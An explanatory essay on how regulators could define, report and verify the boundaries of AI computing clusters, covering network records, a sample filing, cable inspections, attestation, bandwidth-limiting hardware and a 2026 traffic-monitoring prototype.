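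*Robotron*, by Sung, Tie and colleagues, describes an early system that Facebook, now Meta, had used since 2008 to manage tens of thousands of network devices. The system turned a network design into settings for each device, then monitored the devices for departures from the design.

This approach seems to have survived the growth of AI clusters. *Matryoshka* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the software Meta has used to design nearly 900 data-center networks, including one for 100,000 GPUs. The software relies on FBNet, a database that Meta treats as the authoritative record of its networks, and generates the settings for every switch. The same inputs always produce the same settings, so an auditor with access to the software could, in principle, regenerate them and compare them with those on the switches.

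Meta's networks change constantly. Over one year, its engineers generally ran between 800 and 2,000 Matryoshka operations a week, but most were for front-end networks. Cai and colleagues describe the back end as more predetermined and stable, so a quarterly report on the back-end scale-out network would go out of date more slowly than the weekly totals suggest. Cai and colleagues also mention direct links between the rack switches of the front-end and back-end networks, so a regulator with a map of the back end alone would miss some paths between machines.

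### What the records miss

A fiber without transceivers carries no signal, so it doesn't appear in neighbor discovery, traffic counters or the subnet manager's map. Only the drawings and the cable map show it, if someone has kept them up to date.

Links that belong to other companies are harder to document. An operator that leases a connection from a telecom carrier knows the two ends and the speed it pays for, but perhaps not the equipment in between. If different companies own the halls at the two ends, each company's database may cover only part of the path. Inside a colocation facility, the landlord's cross-connect records can fill part of this gap.

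Engineers plan many links that they never build. Google's engineers compare several "what-if" models before committing to one as the plan of record. A duty to report planned links should cover only links in the plan of record, or the regulator will also receive many rejected options.

Optical circuit switches cause the most trouble. They pass light along without reading the data, so in neighbor discovery the devices at the two far ends look like direct neighbors, and the optical switch between them doesn't show up at all. The connections can also change far more often than anyone would collect neighbor lists. The system that Ding and Kataria built changes them during pauses in communication, and in a simulated training run the median pause lasted 187 milliseconds on 2,048 GPUs and 24 milliseconds on 16,384. (Other designs set the connections before a job starts, which makes them easier to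 record.)

The operator can still calculate the most bandwidth that such a switch *could* provide between two groups, which is what matters for the boundary. Suppose an optical switch has 150 ports connected to each of two halls, at 400 Gbit/s per port. If it currently joins each port to another port from the same hall, the bandwidth between the halls is zero. If it joins each port to one from the other hall, the bandwidth is

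150 × 400 Gbit/s = 60 Tbit/s,

which is enough to exchange the gradients of a trillion-parameter model in about 0.27 seconds.

### A filing without a full map

A regulator doesn't need to know where every cable runs to decide how many clusters an operator has. A short filing could contain:

- each group of machines, normally a data hall, and its location;
- the number and type of accelerators in each group, and the scale-out bandwidth of each accelerator;
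- the cut bandwidth between groups, including disabled links, with any bare fibers listed separately;
- the owner of each link;
- the date of the figures, and any changes in the plan of record for the next six months.

For example, an operator might have 60,000 H100s in each of halls A and B, which are in the same building, and 20,000 in hall C, in another city. Each H100 has 400 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth.

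| Groups | Installed links | Cut bandwidth | Ratio to what the smaller group can send | Owner of the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 × 400 Gbit/s | 40 Tbit/s | 1/600 | Operator |
| A and C | 1 × 400 Gbit/s | 0.4 Tbit/s | 1/20,000 | Carrier |
| B and C | None | 0 | 0 | None |

With the illustrative minimum ratio of 1/1,000, A and B form one reportable cluster and C is separate. A regulator could reach this result in a few minutes and later apply a different ratio without asking for new data.

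The rule should set the size of the groups, because a regulator can merge small groups but can't divide large ones. Meta's five-building cluster has 20 halls, which make 190 pairs. Most pairs probably have no direct links, since their data passes through shared switches. The operator could then report 20 figures instead of 190, one for each hall's bandwidth into the shared switches, plus the links between buildings. A laptop could check all 524,287 ways to divide the 20 halls into two groups and find the division with the weakest connection.

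BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, covering models as well as clusters. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarter. An operator with a database like MALT could probably produce the network figures in a small fraction of that time, since most of the work is writing the query and checking it once. A company that keeps its wiring plans in spreadsheets, as some of Google's teams did before MALT, would need longer. The follow-up could also take more time than the filing. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, companies had 30 days to answer the first set of questions and seven days for each later request for clarification.

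The security risk is a stronger objection. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although companies would have sent their quarterly notifications by email. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such data unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defense, but this doesn't protect the data from theft. A full network map, with device names, addresses and cable routes, could help an intruder find a way in or a saboteur choose which duct to cut.

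The short filing contains none of that. It does reveal how many chips are in each hall, but outsiders such as Epoch AI already estimate the totals for many sites. Planned links are probably the most sensitive item, because a competitor could use them to work out when the operator will be ready for a larger training run. The operator could keep the full map on its own premises and show it to inspectors there.

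### Inspecting the cables

An inspector can compare the operator's records with the building itself. Nobody can trace several hundred thousand cables, so the inspector would check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the entries are false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the entries in a cable map are wrong, an inspector who checks 300 random entries has a 95% chance of finding an error. Sampling is therefore a good test of whether the operator keeps careful records, but it works poorly when only a few links are hidden. The hall with three layers of switches has about 300,000 switch ports. If 100 of them lead to undeclared cables, an inspector would have to trace about 9,000 random ports to have a 95% chance of finding one.

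Checking the places where cables leave the hall is much quicker. An undeclared cable to another hall has to pass through a wall, floor or ceiling, and these have a limited number of openings. The inspector also has to check the equipment at the ends of the cables, because one cable can contain hundreds of fibers and the transceivers determine how much data each fiber carries.

Operators can change the cabling after the inspector leaves, so Scher and Thiergart suggest random repeat visits and security cameras. They also want checks on the supply chain for network equipment, to prevent anyone from tampering with approved slow cables to make them faster. Because a wireless link at 5G speeds could be enough for some kinds of shared training, they propose enclosing each group of chips in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. These precautions are for agreements between rival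 states. A domestic reporting rule could rely more on penalties for false filings, backed by occasional visits.

Site staff are another source of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. They consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Such programs may work better for detecting hidden cables than software changes, because a single engineer can change the settings that divide a network, while a hundred hidden links need installers, spare parts and someone to repair them.

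### Evidence from the machines

Software can monitor the network between inspections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions several NVIDIA programs that give operators detailed information about a cluster, including UFM for the network and DCGM for the cluster as a whole. These may be the easiest source of information if the operator cooperates. It is unclear whether a regulator could rely on them if the operator wanted to deceive the regulator. Clusters with equipment from other manufacturers may also use different programs.

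Attestation would make such data harder to falsify. A protected part of a device signs each reading with a secret key, so an outsider can check which device produced the reading and that nobody altered it afterward. But a signed traffic counter doesn't reveal a link's capacity, because a low reading could come from a slow link or from a fast one that happened to be idle. Ports without signed counters also don't appear in the results.

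Attestation also can't easily establish the extent of a cluster, because a network card or switch only has information about the devices directly connected to it. An outsider would have to combine signed statements from thousands of devices and make sure that none were missing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed remotely verifying which chips are part of the same cluster as an unsolved problem.

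*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that the operator list which devices may communicate, with a unique identifier for each, and that encryption enforce the list. The devices would encrypt their traffic, so a cable to an undeclared machine would be of little use without the right keys. The cluster's boundary would then depend on who controls the keys. If the operator could issue new keys by itself, the encryption would be no better evidence of separation than InfiniBand partitions, which an operator can change in minutes. Requiring a regulator's approval for changes would make the evidence much stronger, but it would also involve the regulator in the daily running of the network.

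A network tap copies the data that crosses a link. Baker and colleagues propose using taps that both sides have examined to check whether the data exchanged between chips matches the operator's declared work. Operators could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. Nobody has yet worked out how to analyze the copied data to show that the cluster did the declared work and nothing else.

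Network taps collect far more than a regulator needs to draw a cluster boundary. The regulator only needs to know how much data can pass between two halls, but a tap copies the data itself, which may include the parameters of an unreleased model. A tap also can't detect a link that nobody told the inspectors about, so it doesn't replace a physical inspection.

### Groups that can't easily be joined

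An operator can also make the links between groups of chips too slow for joint training. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips with fast links to one another and very little bandwidth to anything else. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes it, the manufacturer or operator would authorize each chip to connect only to the others in its set. The chips would test for changes, such as an added chip or altered firmware, and stop working if they found any. In a more flexible version, each chip could connect to a limited number of others, and a regulator could raise or lower that limit.

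Large clusters have failures many times a day, so operators need a way to replace broken chips in a set that doesn't also let them enlarge the set. The barrier between sets also has to hold everywhere, because copies of a model can pool their gradients within each set first, and a few compromised devices might then be enough to carry the combined result between sets.

Network equipment could provide a similar arrangement for chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart describe a device with a physical switch that sets the connection to either full speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, or 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera, without access to the model or the code.

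They calculate the lower speed for groups of 128 H100s and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary data-parallel training would need about 131 GB/s in each direction for every group, while the text for inference would need at most 85 kB/s. They estimate that training methods that send far less data would still need about 13 MB/s. The limit of 1 Mbit/s (125 kB/s) would slow even those methods by a factor of about 100 and still leave room for the text.

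Loading the model onto the chips at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days, so the switch would have to allow full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. The operator could also remove the equipment fairly easily, which is convenient if the rules change but is a serious weakness if the operator decides to ignore them.

Operators that only run finished models might agree to keep their chips in small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, in exchange for less scrutiny. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that users who can prove their chips are set up this way might not have to show in detail what they do with the chips.

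### The July 2026 prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built and tested a simple system of this kind. They used two nodes with two A100 GPUs each, joined by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. Software on each node recorded the traffic every 15 seconds and sent the figures to a database, which raised an alarm when the traffic exceeded a set level.

In one comparison, training sent roughly 1 GB/s between nodes and inference about 10 kB/s, a 100,000-fold difference. Other training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. A proposed limit of 1 MB/s would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Text, image and video generation all stayed below that limit. The monitor also flagged a test of low-communication training, though better versions of such methods might one day fit within the limit.

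The margin is narrower than the factor of 100,000 suggests. Image generation peaked at about 700 kB/s, and loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate that a 72-GPU node serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, takes in and sends out about 1.4 MB/s of text, which is already more than their limit. A workable limit would have to depend on the size of the group and on what it produces.

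The limit also has to surround a group of chips large enough to hold a whole copy of the model. In the prototype, the main text model ran on a single node, so its chips didn't need to exchange partial results with the other node. If a copy were spread over several nodes, as is common in commercial services, a limit of 1 MB/s between those nodes would stop inference as well.

The most serious weakness is security. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls the computers that measure and report the traffic. Their monitor covers the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each node, but not every network card or the management network. It can also miss short bursts between readings, so they recommend a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. The limit doesn't restrict training that fits inside one group. It may also do little to restrict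 reinforcement learning, where a model generates a lot of text and learns from the results, because much of that work is inference.

The prototype's limit is roughly 1/3,000 of the lowest cutoff in the legal definitions, the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s (about 3.1 GB/s). Even the heavier training runs in the experiment averaged only 16 to 24 Gbit/s, so two groups of machines can be below the treaty's cutoff and still have enough bandwidth to train a model together.

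The cutoff that defines a cluster can't also serve as the limit that prevents joint training, because a cutoff as low as 1 MB/s would count ordinary office networks as fast links. An operator that wants credit for keeping two halls separate would have to accept a second, much lower limit on the links between them, enforced by equipment that it can't secretly change.
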